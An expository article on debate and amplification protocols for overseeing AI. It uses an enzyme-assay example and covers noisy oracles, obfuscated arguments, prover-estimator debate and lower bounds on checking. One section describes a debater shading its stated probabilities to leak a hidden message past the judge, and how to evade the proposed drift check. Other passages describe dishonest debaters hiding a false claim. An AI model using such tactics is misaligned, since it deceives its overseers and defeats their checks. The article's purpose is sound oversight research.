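Alice also can't protect herself by including her own doubt in the probabilities she states. If she is 99% sure that a test will come out positive, and it always does, her stated 0.99 is off by six times the tolerance. The oracle's probability describes how the experiment's result varies, which doesn't depend on what Alice knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, as future work, finding a way to separate inherent randomness from a judge's lack of knowledge.

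These numbers come from a proof that has to work for every *K*-Lipschitz procedure, against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, when each reading is a single bit, so they are not recommendations for a laboratory. Real instruments often return more than a bit. If the urease assay measures enzyme speed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the judge only has to tell 8% from 30%, a judge who averages two runs will be wrong about one time in a thousand.

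Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. The Lean version uses different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust those. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the documentation for the code, the Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and measures its complexity only in oracle queries. It requires the Lipschitz condition only for the question at hand, so it also applies to a judge whose procedure is stable on this question but not on others. The code replaces the joint draw with random numbers supplied from outside. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) calls the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper a baby step.

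### What repetition cannot remove

Theorem 6.2 assumes that every answer from the oracle is an independent draw, even when the judge repeats a question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind a random person answering each time. Laboratory repeats are usually much less independent, since the same technician may use the same batch of enzyme on the same machine. Averaging such repeats reduces the noise but not the bias they share.

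Even a slight correlation between the errors in different runs limits the precision that more runs can add. Suppose that 90% of wells read yes and that the errors in any two wells have a correlation of 1%, perhaps because the wells share a batch of enzyme. The standard error of the average then never falls below 3 percentage points, which is 18 times the tolerance of 1/600. Twenty million such runs give about the same precision as 100 independent ones. The judge can reduce this error by spreading the runs over several batches, machines and laboratories. Errors specific to one laboratory then vary from run to run and average out like noise, though the judge has to pay for the extra laboratories.

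Repeating an experiment does not remove errors that come from the method itself. *Identifying SARS-CoV-2 antiviral compounds by screening for small molecule inhibitors* describes a search for compounds that block an enzyme of the coronavirus that causes COVID-19. The researchers retested 33 promising compounds under the original conditions, and 27 blocked the enzyme again. A judge who relied on repetition would have found this reassuring. When the researchers then added a small amount of detergent, which breaks up clumps of molecules, and made two other changes, only 5 of the 27 still worked about as well as before. More runs under the original conditions would not have revealed any of the 22 failures. Clumping may not explain all of them, because the researchers had also changed the enzyme's substrate and raised the concentration of its fuel.

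*A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity* gives the example of clotrimazole, an antifungal drug that blocks three unrelated enzymes by clumping.

Bias of this kind would also make the result of a debate misleading when both debaters play perfectly. If a clumping compound makes the urease assay read yes in nearly every well, Alice's accurate answer is a probability close to 1. If Bob challenged this figure, the judge's repeats would confirm it. A debater who instead based the probability on the compound's true effect would lose. The theorem guarantees only that the verdict matches what the procedure would output with this assay.

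The judge could learn more about a clumping compound from one extra assay with detergent than from 20 million without it. But the protocol lets the judge repeat only the query that Bob disputes, not replace it with a better one, so the procedure's designer has to include the detergent test as a separate step.

### When the oracle is wrong about some questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues distinguish two versions of their open problem about an oracle that answers some queries wrongly, and Theorem 6.2 solves neither. In the first, the errors can fall on any set of queries up to a limited size, as they might if an assay failed on every compound that clumps. In the second, the wrong answers can be anything, but they fall on randomly selected queries, as they might if someone mislabelled a few vials. The second version should be easier to handle, since a debater can't know in advance which queries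 to target.

The post by UK AISI proposes a partial answer for human judges. The protocol assumes that the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of queries, without knowing which. Bob chooses a rule that marks up to that fraction as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked query, he may replace the oracle's answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors. (For procedures that tolerate a fraction ε of wrong answers, *How to Avoid Debate* needs only on the order of 1/ε checks and no second debater.)

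This standard is demanding for an argument like the urease one, because the main claim depends on all twelve supporting claims and Bob wins if he can rewrite a single answer. Alice would have to back each claim with several different tests, so that one wrong result couldn't overturn the claim.

Much also depends on which queries the fraction refers to. If it refers to a million possible assays, an ε of 0.1% lets Bob mark 1,000 of them, more than enough to cover every test in the urease dispute. A commenter on the post raises the same objection with a more abstract example, in which Bob uses his whole allowance on the few answers that bear on the question. If the fraction refers only to queries that trained debaters bring to the judge, the allowance is harder to abuse, but the judge needs evidence that the oracle is reliable on those unusual queries.

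In another comment on UK AISI's post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε when many questions for human judges have no known answer. Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the post, replies that more expensive human judgments could sometimes serve as a reference. Otherwise, he suggests, developers might raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, which he describes as not amazing.

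Laboratories have an advantage here because they can test an assay on compounds whose behaviour they already know. A judge could add clotrimazole, which is known to clump, to the urease assay. If it appeared to block urease, and the effect vanished with detergent, the judge would know that clumping compounds can cause false positives in the assay. Such tests give an error rate for known types of failure, but the judge would still have to guess at the unknown ones.

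### Shading within the tolerance

The judge has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a debater can exploit this. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study what Alice could do in the protocol of Theorem 6.2 if she wants both to win and to influence what else the judge learns. In one example, Alice correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses her evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though the debate is only about whether the bridge is unsafe.

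In their mathematical model, the hidden message is a single yes or no. Alice estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ to every estimate if the message is yes, or subtracts it if the message is no. As long as Δ is below 1/(16*d*), which is 1/2400 when *K* is 1, an honest Bob will almost never be able to challenge her successfully. Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the procedure itself would output yes.

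The shading is tiny at each step, but the same message affects every step. Holland and colleagues prove that the judge's record gains information about the message at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, up to a ceiling set by how uncertain the message was initially. Suppose Δ is 1/2400 and the procedure has 5.76 million steps, each with a true probability of one half. The shading then adds or removes about 2,400 ones, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 1,200. Someone who knew what to look for could read the message correctly about 98% of the time.

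A larger Δ sends Alice's message faster but makes a challenge more likely. Bob challenges when his estimate differs from hers by at least 1/(2*d*), which is 1/300 when *K* is 1. Once Δ is clearly above that threshold, Alice almost always loses. These results assume true probabilities between 1% and 99%, since Alice has little room to shade her estimate when a step is nearly certain.

The verdict is fairly safe because, by the Lipschitz condition, a shading of 1/2400 at every step changes the probability of a yes by at most 1/2400 when *K* is 1. Other uses of the transcript are riskier. For example, a chemist who averaged Alice's stated frequencies over millions of steps would get a biased figure, and checking individual entries against the judge's tolerance would not reveal the bias.

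To fix this, Holland and colleagues propose giving Bob a second kind of challenge. He may object that Alice's figures have drifted in one direction over the last *W* steps, even if no single figure is far enough off to dispute. The judge then samples all *W* steps and adds up the differences between the samples and Alice's figures. Honest errors partly cancel in this sum, while a constant bias accumulates. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time, and an Alice who biases her figures by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins at most 1 time in 150.

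This check requires the judge to take 192*d*² log(100*W*) samples at each of the *W* steps. To catch a shading of 1/2400 with *K* at 1, the window has to cover 256 steps. One drift challenge then takes about 11.2 billion runs, roughly 560 times as many as an ordinary challenge. Alice could also evade the check by shading odd steps one way and even steps the other, according to a code that her reader knows. The differences would cancel in the judge's sum, but the message would still reach her reader. Holland and colleagues accept that the check limits only the strategy they studied and doesn't make the transcript confidential.

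The message becomes clearer with every step, so in a longer procedure the judge has to catch smaller shadings to keep the total leak below a fixed level, and the window has to grow in proportion to *T*. The number of queries the judge makes then grows with the length of the argument, which the original protocol was designed to avoid. In the example with 5.76 million steps, a judge who ran the whole procedure once would make at most 5.76 million queries, about one two-thousandth as many as the drift challenge requires. The record of that run would contain no shading, because Alice would have had no part in writing it.

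## When the challenger cannot tell which claim is false

In the protocols described so far, Bob wins by pointing to an entry that Alice got wrong, so he has to know what each experiment would show. But a debater can be sure that a conclusion is false without knowing what is wrong with the argument for it. Suppose both debaters have learned from data on thousands of compounds that the new compound almost certainly doesn't block urease. Alice argues that it does, and her argument depends on 1,000 assay results that nobody has measured. Bob is confident that at least one of the results she states is false, but he can't say which, and Alice may not know either.

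### One flaw among many claims

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report this problem from their 2020 tests of debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but gave no clue to where the error was. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater shows that it isn't prime by running a standard test that doesn't find the factors. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none between *X* and the number itself. At least one of these two claims is false. But if the honest debater always knew which one, it could factor the number by repeating the process on smaller and smaller ranges, and nobody knows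 an efficient way to factor such a number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble, since a judge might see that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor is therefore weak evidence that the number is prime.

They also give a general recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. If *A* is true, the implication is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the implication holds, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody who is unsure about *A* can tell which. The debater can then split each claim again in a similar way. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. In the physics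 debates, the dishonest side used relevant statements that sounded like ones an honest debater would make.

When the challenger cannot tell which claim is false, a dishonest argument looks much like an honest one to the judge. Random checks always succeed on the honest argument and nearly always succeed on the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano partly expanded two honest physics arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 claims before it was half complete. The largest disagreement at the leaves was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to rule correctly, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

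They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably reveal a flaw when the argument is wrong. So the argument has to be short, or robust enough that it fails only if many of its claims are false. Amplification has the same weakness. Barnes explains in a reply to a reader that a decomposition can include questions the assistant doesn't know how to answer, and that the overseer can't always recognise this without expanding the whole tree of questions.

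The one-query protocol avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step in a form the judge could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this form may be far too long to produce, because an AI system can reach an answer through learned shortcuts that would take many more steps to justify to a person. Having Alice give a short version and expand only the step that Bob disputes is unsafe when the short version includes answers to questions that neither debater can settle. Bob then can't tell which step to dispute, so Alice would have to expand them all.

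### Putting a probability on every claim

A protocol from June 2025 relieves Bob of the search. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version, which corrects an error in the main theorem of the first preprint. Alice, the prover, still splits claims into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true:

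1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. If these imply a different probability for the current claim than the one he gave before, Alice gains if she named the direction correctly and loses if she named the wrong one.
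4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate returns to step 2 with that claim.
5. At a leaf, the judge runs the experiment and scores Bob's probability against the result in the same way.

Suppose exactly one of the twelve urease claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says the compound doesn't work and that each of the twelve claims has an 11 in 12 chance of being true. Alice picks one claim and has to say whether his probability for it is too high or too low. If she says 11/12 is too low, she gains 1/12 when the claim is true, which happens eleven times out of twelve, and loses 11/12 when it is false. On average she gains nothing, so Bob has answered the argument without finding the false claim.

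He could use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If all twelve claims are true, Bob can still say that the compound fails and that each claim has an 11/12 chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the compound but only slightly wrong about each claim. If each of the twelve rests on twelve more, and each of those on another twelve, his error on each claim at the lowest level is only 1/1,728. To make honesty the better strategy, the protocol multiplies the stakes by a fixed number ρ at each level. This works only if Bob's error can't shrink by more than a factor of ρ per level.

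Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a decomposition to be ρ-stable: if each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the verdict on the main claim changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are arranged. For the twelve urease claims, ρ must be at least 12. If no stable argument exists, the protocol may reject a true claim, but it still discourages false ones.

With *d* levels, an honest Alice who knows the answer to every claim in a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average. Bob has a strategy that limits a dishonest Alice's average earnings to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. The formal result is that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, for some small ε.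 The theorem assumes that her argument is stable on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions, and that she knows every answer in it on all but the same fraction. With ρ at 4, *d* at 3 and ε at 1%, she is right more than 95% of the time if each condition fails on at most 1 question in 25,600. This is an average over questions, so the judge can't tell from it whether the verdict on urease is correct.

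The most demanding part is Bob's computation, which grows with 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of claims in each split. This factor is about 69 billion for twelve claims and has 90 digits for 99, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as a small constant. Their proof constructs Bob's strategy using a procedure that would need the true answers at every step. The proof therefore shows that a good strategy exists, but developers would have to find one through training.

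Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with small language models but didn't test obfuscated arguments. Their prover and estimator started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and debated reading-comprehension questions, with stronger commercial models as the oracle. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% throughout training, and the prover hardly changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the supporting claims had little to do with the main one, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, but with such small models and shallow debates, they can't rule out that the models simply lacked the ability.

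In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports a claim, although the judge needs some reason to think the evidence is independent. In a reply to their post, Barnes praises the formal work but doesn't think it solves her original examples. A judge could always avoid being misled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and the new protocol accepts them only if Alice can find a stable version. Barnes adds that the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

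*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a different remedy, in which Bob challenges Alice to solve a related problem whose answer he has planted. If she solves it, she has shown she can handle problems of that kind. This works in some of the post's examples and fails in others. In a laboratory, Bob could do something similar by sending Alice a coded vial whose contents only he knows.

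Another reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asks what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answers that the two must have similar abilities and knowledge, as two copies of one model would. Experiments can easily make their knowledge unequal, because Alice might have run the assays privately. She could then steer the debate to the one false claim, say that Bob's 11/12 is too high, and collect 11/12 for exposing her own lie. Her reward would no longer depend on whether the compound works.

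### How thinly a lie can spread

Li and colleagues published a protocol in October 2026 that doesn't depend on what Alice knows. It uses fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily sparse, hidden errors in a conclusion's supporting claims can overturn it. *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2016) traces the measure to Tal and, independently, to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. Up to a constant factor, it equals the randomized certificate complexity, which is roughly the number of random checks a verifier needs to make on an untrusted proof.

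To define it, take a rule that turns the answers to *q* supporting claims into a verdict on the main claim, and the answers that Alice has stated. A sensitive block is a set of claims whose answers would change the verdict if all of them were reversed. Give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*_B. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight:

maximise Σ *w*_B over all sensitive blocks, with every *w*_B ≥ 0 and, for each claim *i*, Σ *w*_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain *i*

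These weights describe a liar's best way to hide false claims. Suppose the solution is 50, and the liar picks a block to falsify at random, in proportion to the weights. This overturns the verdict every time, yet each claim has at most a 1/50 chance of being false.

Every linear program of this kind has a dual, a second program with the same solution. Here the dual gives a weight *t*_i to each claim instead of each block:

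minimise Σ *t*_i over all claims, with every *t*_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block *B*, Σ *t*_i ≥ 1 over the claims in *B*

Bob can use the dual weights to choose which claim to check without knowing any of the answers. If Alice's verdict is false, the claims she has answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them changes the verdict. Every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1. So if Bob picks claim *i* with probability *t*_i divided by the total weight of all the claims, his chance of picking a wrongly answered claim is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

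If any one of the twelve urease claims is false, the conclusion is overturned, so every *t*_i is 1 and the sensitivity is 12. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ.

### Ninety-nine studies

Li and colleagues illustrate the measure with a claim that everyone agrees to accept if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If there are 99 papers, a majority is 50.

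If Alice says that 66 studies support the claim, at least 17 of those 66 must be false to bring the number down to 49. The dual solution gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the main claim is false and Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a false one.

If Alice says that only 50 studies support the claim, a single bad one is enough to overturn it. Each of the 50 then has a weight of 1, the sensitivity is 50, and Bob's chance may be as low as 2%. The sensitivity falls quickly as the majority grows:

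| Studies said to support the claim | Number that must be false to overturn it | Sensitivity | Bob's lowest chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

The measure relies on the voting rule being correct. If most of the studies are sound but the claim is still false, Bob's sampling won't reveal the error.

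### The protocol of October 2026

Before the debate, the parties agree on a rule for combining answers, a limit ρ on sensitivity and a number of levels *d*. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits the current claim into smaller ones and answers each. If the agreed rule, applied to these answers, doesn't give the verdict she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob solves the dual program. If the sensitivity is above ρ, Alice loses.
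4. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, using the dual weights. Alice now has to defend her answer to that claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After *d* levels, the judge runs the one experiment that settles the remaining claim. Alice wins if the result matches her answer.

An honest Alice with a true claim always wins if she can find a decomposition within the limit and knows the answers in it. If her main answer is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. Whenever Alice defends a false answer, some of the smaller answers she gives must also be false, because the agreed rule would produce the correct verdict from true ones. These false answers form a sensitive block with a dual weight of at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice has to defend another false answer at the next level.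 If this happens at all *d* levels, she reaches the leaf with a false answer and the experiment contradicts it. The only other way for her to leave this path is to fail one of the checks, which also makes her lose.

With ρ at 4 and three levels, a single run catches a lie with probability at least 1/64. This may not sound like much, but the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim if Alice loses even once. After 293 runs, the chance that a lie has survived all of them is below 1%. If each claim in the tree depends on a vote among 99 smaller ones, the full tree has 99³, or 970,299, leaves. At $200 per assay, 293 tests cost $58,600 and testing every leaf would cost $194 million. (A judge who stopped as soon as 50 votes were confirmed at each split would still need 125,000 tests.)

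Both debaters know before they start that the honest strategy is best on every question, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average, and only if Bob can adapt to Alice's strategy. Private test results also give a dishonest Alice no advantage here, because Bob's random choice doesn't depend on what she knows.

The limit on sensitivity is restrictive. Under a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 of the 99 studies to support her. If she splits the claim that a study is sound into ten steps that must all be sound, the split has a sensitivity of 10, and she loses even if the study is flawless. Each extra level of depth also multiplies the number of runs by about four, so ten levels would take about 4.8 million runs. Random sampling would be a poor choice for the twelve urease claims, because the judge would need 53 runs to catch a lie with 99% probability and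 could test all twelve claims instead.

The protocol assumes the oracle never errs, so noise becomes a problem if the oracle is a laboratory. With an assay that reads correctly nine times in ten, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least one of the 293 runs. The judge could repeat each leaf test 15 times and take the majority. An honest Alice would then have about a 99% chance of surviving all the runs, and the total would rise to 4,395 assays. This works only if the errors are independent.

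### Why no checker can do much better

The earlier figure of 800 queries for a tree of 1,000 leaf claims comes from a general lower bound that Li and colleagues prove. They treat the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker, which sees the whole tree of claims, can question Alice as much as it likes and makes at most *m* queries to the oracle. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, and the checker reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε whether the main claim is true or false. Then:

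*m* ≥ (1 − 2ε) ρ^*d*

The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, every answer in the tree is true. The checker's plan for choosing which leaves to test may involve chance, so each leaf has some probability of being tested, and these probabilities add up to at most *m*.

We choose a sensitive block of leaves at random, in proportion to the weights *w*_B for the whole tree. If the whole tree has sensitivity *R*, each leaf falls in the chosen block with probability at most 1/*R*. The checker therefore makes at most *m*/*R* tests inside the block on average, so at least one block gets no more tests than this average. In the second world, the results in that block are reversed and everything else is the same.

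The main claim is now false, but Alice can say what she said before. The checker gets the same evidence in both worlds unless it tests a leaf in the block, so its probability of accepting the claim differs between them by at most *m*/*R*. A checker that is right with probability 1 − ε in both worlds accepts with probability at least 1 − ε in the first and at most ε in the second. These probabilities differ by at least 1 − 2ε, so *m* must be at least (1 − 2ε)*R*.

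To finish the proof, Li and colleagues show that *R* is at least ρ^*d*. At the top split, some sensitive block of claims receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's tests. Below each of those claims, another block receives at most 1/ρ of the tests made there. After *d* levels, a liar has found a set of leaves that overturns the main claim and receives at most 1/ρ^*d* of all the tests.

Suppose every vote in the tree of 99-way votes splits 66 to 33, in either direction. The sensitivity is then 66/17 at each split. To be right 99% of the time, the judge and Bob need at least 58 tests between them, about a fifth of the 293 that the protocol uses. A cleverer method might therefore use fewer tests than the protocol, but it would still need dozens.

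### Who already knows the result

This bound doesn't contradict the one-query protocol, in which Bob has already found the false entry before the judge runs its single experiment.

For the same three-level tree, the number of experiments depends on what Bob knows at the start:

| Method | What Bob knows at the start | Bob's experiments | Judge's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-query debate | Every result | 0 | 1 |
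| One-query debate | No results | Up to 970,299 | 1 |
| Bob samples privately and reports any false leaf | No results | Up to 293 | At most 1 |
| Protocol of Li and colleagues | No results | 0 | Up to 293 |

The third method combines the other two. Bob uses the dual weights to test leaves himself and calls on the judge only if he finds a false one. This is useful if the judge's time costs more than the assays. But if Bob starts with no information about the results, the total can't fall below 58, however he and the judge divide the work.

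### When one experiment settles several claims

The lower bound assumes that every leaf has a different question. Li and colleagues explain why with an extreme case. If a main claim requires all its leaves to be true, but every leaf has the same question, one query settles them all, so counting the leaves would greatly overstate the work.

In physical science, the answers to different questions are also often linked. Li and colleagues don't discuss this, so the following is an inference from their proof. Suppose twelve leaf claims state that the compound slows urease to under a tenth of its normal speed at twelve increasing doses. The theorem doesn't assume that the results are related, so a liar could hide a single false claim at, say, the seventh dose, and the sensitivity is 12. But if adding more of the compound never speeds the enzyme up, a false claim at the seventh dose means that the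 claims at all the lower doses are false too. Every possible set of errors then includes the lowest dose, so one test there shows whether all twelve claims are true, and the effective sensitivity is 1.

The proof constructs its second world by reversing an arbitrary block of results. If a law of nature rules out some of those worlds, the true minimum number of tests may be lower. Errors with a common cause, such as a mislabelled batch of enzyme, are also easier to find than isolated ones because they affect many leaves at once.

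The judge can use such a link only if it has good reason to believe the link holds. For example, a compound might come out of solution at high doses, so that the enzyme speeds up again. The claim that more compound never speeds up the enzyme would be false, and a test at the lowest dose would be misleading about the rest. Alice should have to state the link as a separate claim, which Bob can dispute, and the judge may need to use some of its budget to test it.

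### Getting past the bound

The other main assumption is that the oracle is a black box. Li and colleagues regard their lower bound as evidence that theorists must relax this assumption to extend debate to more problems. They point to classical results showing that interactive proofs become much stronger when the verifier can use a computation's inner structure, not just its outputs. But they think it implausible that these methods would carry over to human judgment, since somebody would essentially have to read the code that implements it. They leave open whether a weaker relaxation might help.

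Experiments differ in how much a judge can learn without running them. A judge who wants to check a simulation can often read its source code and, without rerunning anything, might find a bug that affects thousands of runs. The laws of chemistry and physics are less complete guides, but they do restrict what a measurement can show. A new field trial is close to a black box. The bound is therefore probably a better guide to the cost of field trials than to the cost of checking software, although Li and colleagues don't make this comparison.

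They also suggest making more use of Bob. In their protocol, he needs to understand only the structure of Alice's argument, even though he may be able to solve the same problems she can. A better protocol might use that ability to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, but they don't yet know how to design one.

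## Oversight without an opposing debater

All the protocols described so far use a second AI system that gains by exposing the first. A judge may not have a second system, or may suspect that two copies of the same model would collude. Amplification needs only copies of one assistant, and two proofs from 2026 show how a judge can check a single untrusted AI.

### Measurements at the ends of the tree

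*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced amplification, in which a human and several copies of an assistant answer questions together. Suppose someone asks such a group whether the compound blocks urease. The human splits this into three questions: whether the vial holds the right compound, whether urease slows down at the stated dose, and whether an unrelated enzyme slows down too. The copy that gets the second question needs to know urease's speed with and without the compound, so it asks two more copies for one number each, and the splitting stops there. Those copies can work out how many wells to fill and what each result would mean, but they can't produce a reading by thinking, so someone has to run the assay and send the numbers back up the tree of questions.

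Amplification's critics and its inventor have discussed this limit. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) doubts that copies that each work for at most a day can together understand something that none of them understands. In the comments, a reader compares the copies to alchemists, who could learn a limited amount in a lifetime and left distilled insights to their successors. A copy would be much worse off than an alchemist because it would have thirty minutes to work instead of thirty years.

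Paul Christiano replied that part of the worry might be about abilities that nobody can break into smaller parts. A scientist may have a skill, learned through years of experience, that no series of small questions can recover. He accepted that if the skill depends on facts about the world, amplification can recover it only by interacting with the world. But he said this had been clear all along, and that amplification was meant only to find a good policy for handling data as they come in, not to produce empirical knowledge without that interaction.

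An amplified system needs a budget for experiments, just as a debate does. Some experiments also take longer than a single copy runs. A copy that works for one day can order a season-long field trial, but it has to leave notes that a later copy can use when the trial ends.

### Paying for each question or paying once

The simplest arrangement is to order an assay whenever a leaf question needs one. If each urease question takes twelve assays at $200 each, testing a new compound costs $2,400.

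Alternatively, developers can buy the assays as training data. The human and the copies answer training questions using real readings, and the assistant learns to give the same answers without them. A thousand assays cost $200,000, which is cheaper once users have asked about 84 compounds. But after training, the assistant predicts results instead of measuring them. It may do well on compounds that resemble those in its training data and badly on a new kind of molecule, where a real measurement would be most useful.

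Assay readings do give developers an external measure of a good answer, which amplification usually lacks. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei keep a human in the process because there is no such measure. With assay readings, developers can hold some back and count the assistant's mistakes. To be 95% confident that it errs less than 2% of the time, they need 149 held-back readings without a single mistake. These readings must also come from the same kinds of compound that users will ask about.

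### Fifty leaves, each 98% reliable

If every question splits into *q* smaller ones, a tree with *d* levels has *q*ᵈ leaves. Five-way splits give 25 leaves after two levels and 625 after four, and measuring all 625 would cost $125,000. Training avoids this expense because it expands only a small part of the tree at a time. The human consults a few copies, which answer from what they have already learned, so the leaves below them are predicted instead of measured, and some predictions will be wrong.

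Suppose a conclusion needs all *n* leaf answers to be right, and each is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The chance that the conclusion fails is:

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With 50 leaves and an error rate of 2%, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about one leaf in a thousand. With 625 leaves at 2%, at least one error is practically certain.

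The result depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. With 50 leaves that each have a 2% chance of error, the conclusion fails only 2% of the time if all the errors come from one misjudgement, such as a mistaken belief about a whole family of molecules, and so occur together. If no two errors ever occur together, the conclusion can fail every time.

Measuring a leaf can also miss problems that the test wasn't designed to find. Yudkowsky describes a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also makes the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals. Running the program confirms that it solves the cube but doesn't reveal the signals. In a debate, an opponent would have a reason to mention them. Christiano proposes having a smarter overseer examine the thinking of the agent that wrote the program, which he calls a hard problem.

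Conclusions that rest on a majority are much safer. If 51 leaves all support a claim, 26 would have to be wrong to overturn it, which almost never happens when each errs independently 2% of the time. The single-AI proofs use this fact.

### Spot checks on one AI's record

Under the definition in *How to Avoid Debate*, a procedure is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. This includes knock-on effects: if a changed answer leads the procedure to run different experiments later, the output still has to stay the same. For a robust procedure, the most economical protocol works as follows:

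1. The AI carries out the whole procedure, including every experiment, and records each query with its answer.
2. It sends the judge a hash of the record. This short fingerprint prevents the AI from switching to a different record later.
3. It proves, with a standard cryptographic protocol, that the agreed procedure leads from the record behind this fingerprint to the claimed conclusion.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and the AI reveals them.
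5. The judge runs those experiments and accepts if every result matches.

After the third step, the AI can only have lied about the results of experiments. If its conclusion is false and the procedure is robust, more than a fraction ε of those results must be false. The chance that all 2/ε random checks miss them is at most 1/*e*², or about 13.5%, where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. The formal theorem gives a weaker bound of one half, which repetition can reduce. The judge doesn't need an opposing debater or knowledge of the results, but the AI has to run every experiment.

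In the earlier example of 99 published studies, suppose only 33 really support a claim and the AI says that most of them do. It must have lied about at least 17, and 13 random checks would miss all of those lies less than 9% of the time. But if 49 studies really support the claim, one lie is enough to create a majority, and 13 checks find it only 13% of the time. The judge can't tell from the record which case it faces, so it needs some other reason to believe that the true vote isn't close. Li and colleagues' protocol avoids this problem by calculating fractional block sensitivity from the AI's stated answers, which the judge can see.

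*How to Avoid Debate* suggests that redundancy could make many tasks robust, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps less when every part of an argument has to hold. Suppose the AI backs each of the twelve urease claims with nine assays and takes the majority. A liar can overturn the conclusion by changing five of the 108 results, so the procedure tolerates only four wrong results. That makes ε 4/108, or 1/27, and the judge has to run 54 checks. Adding more assays per claim never brings the number of checks below 48. A judge who trusted the assay could test the twelve claims directly, with one check each.

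### One query at a random point

Under the other condition in *How to Avoid Debate*, the conclusion no longer has to be robust, but a low-degree polynomial must give the oracle's answer to every query. The arithmetic is done in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Two different polynomials of degree *D* agree at no more than *D* points, so in a very large field, checking one random point will almost always tell them apart.

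The AI builds one polynomial that encodes its queries and another that encodes the answers. It commits to both and proves that they lead to its conclusion. The judge then picks a random point in the field, and the AI states the value of each polynomial there. The judge queries the oracle once to check that it maps the first value to the second. For a million queries, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a false answer goes undetected with a probability of about 3 in 10³¹, provided the cryptography is secure.

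A laboratory couldn't answer that query. If each combination of compound and dose has its own code in the field, the judge's random point will almost never correspond to one of those codes, so there will be no compound and dose to test. Even if a smooth dose-response curve resembles a low-degree polynomial, the proof needs an exact match.

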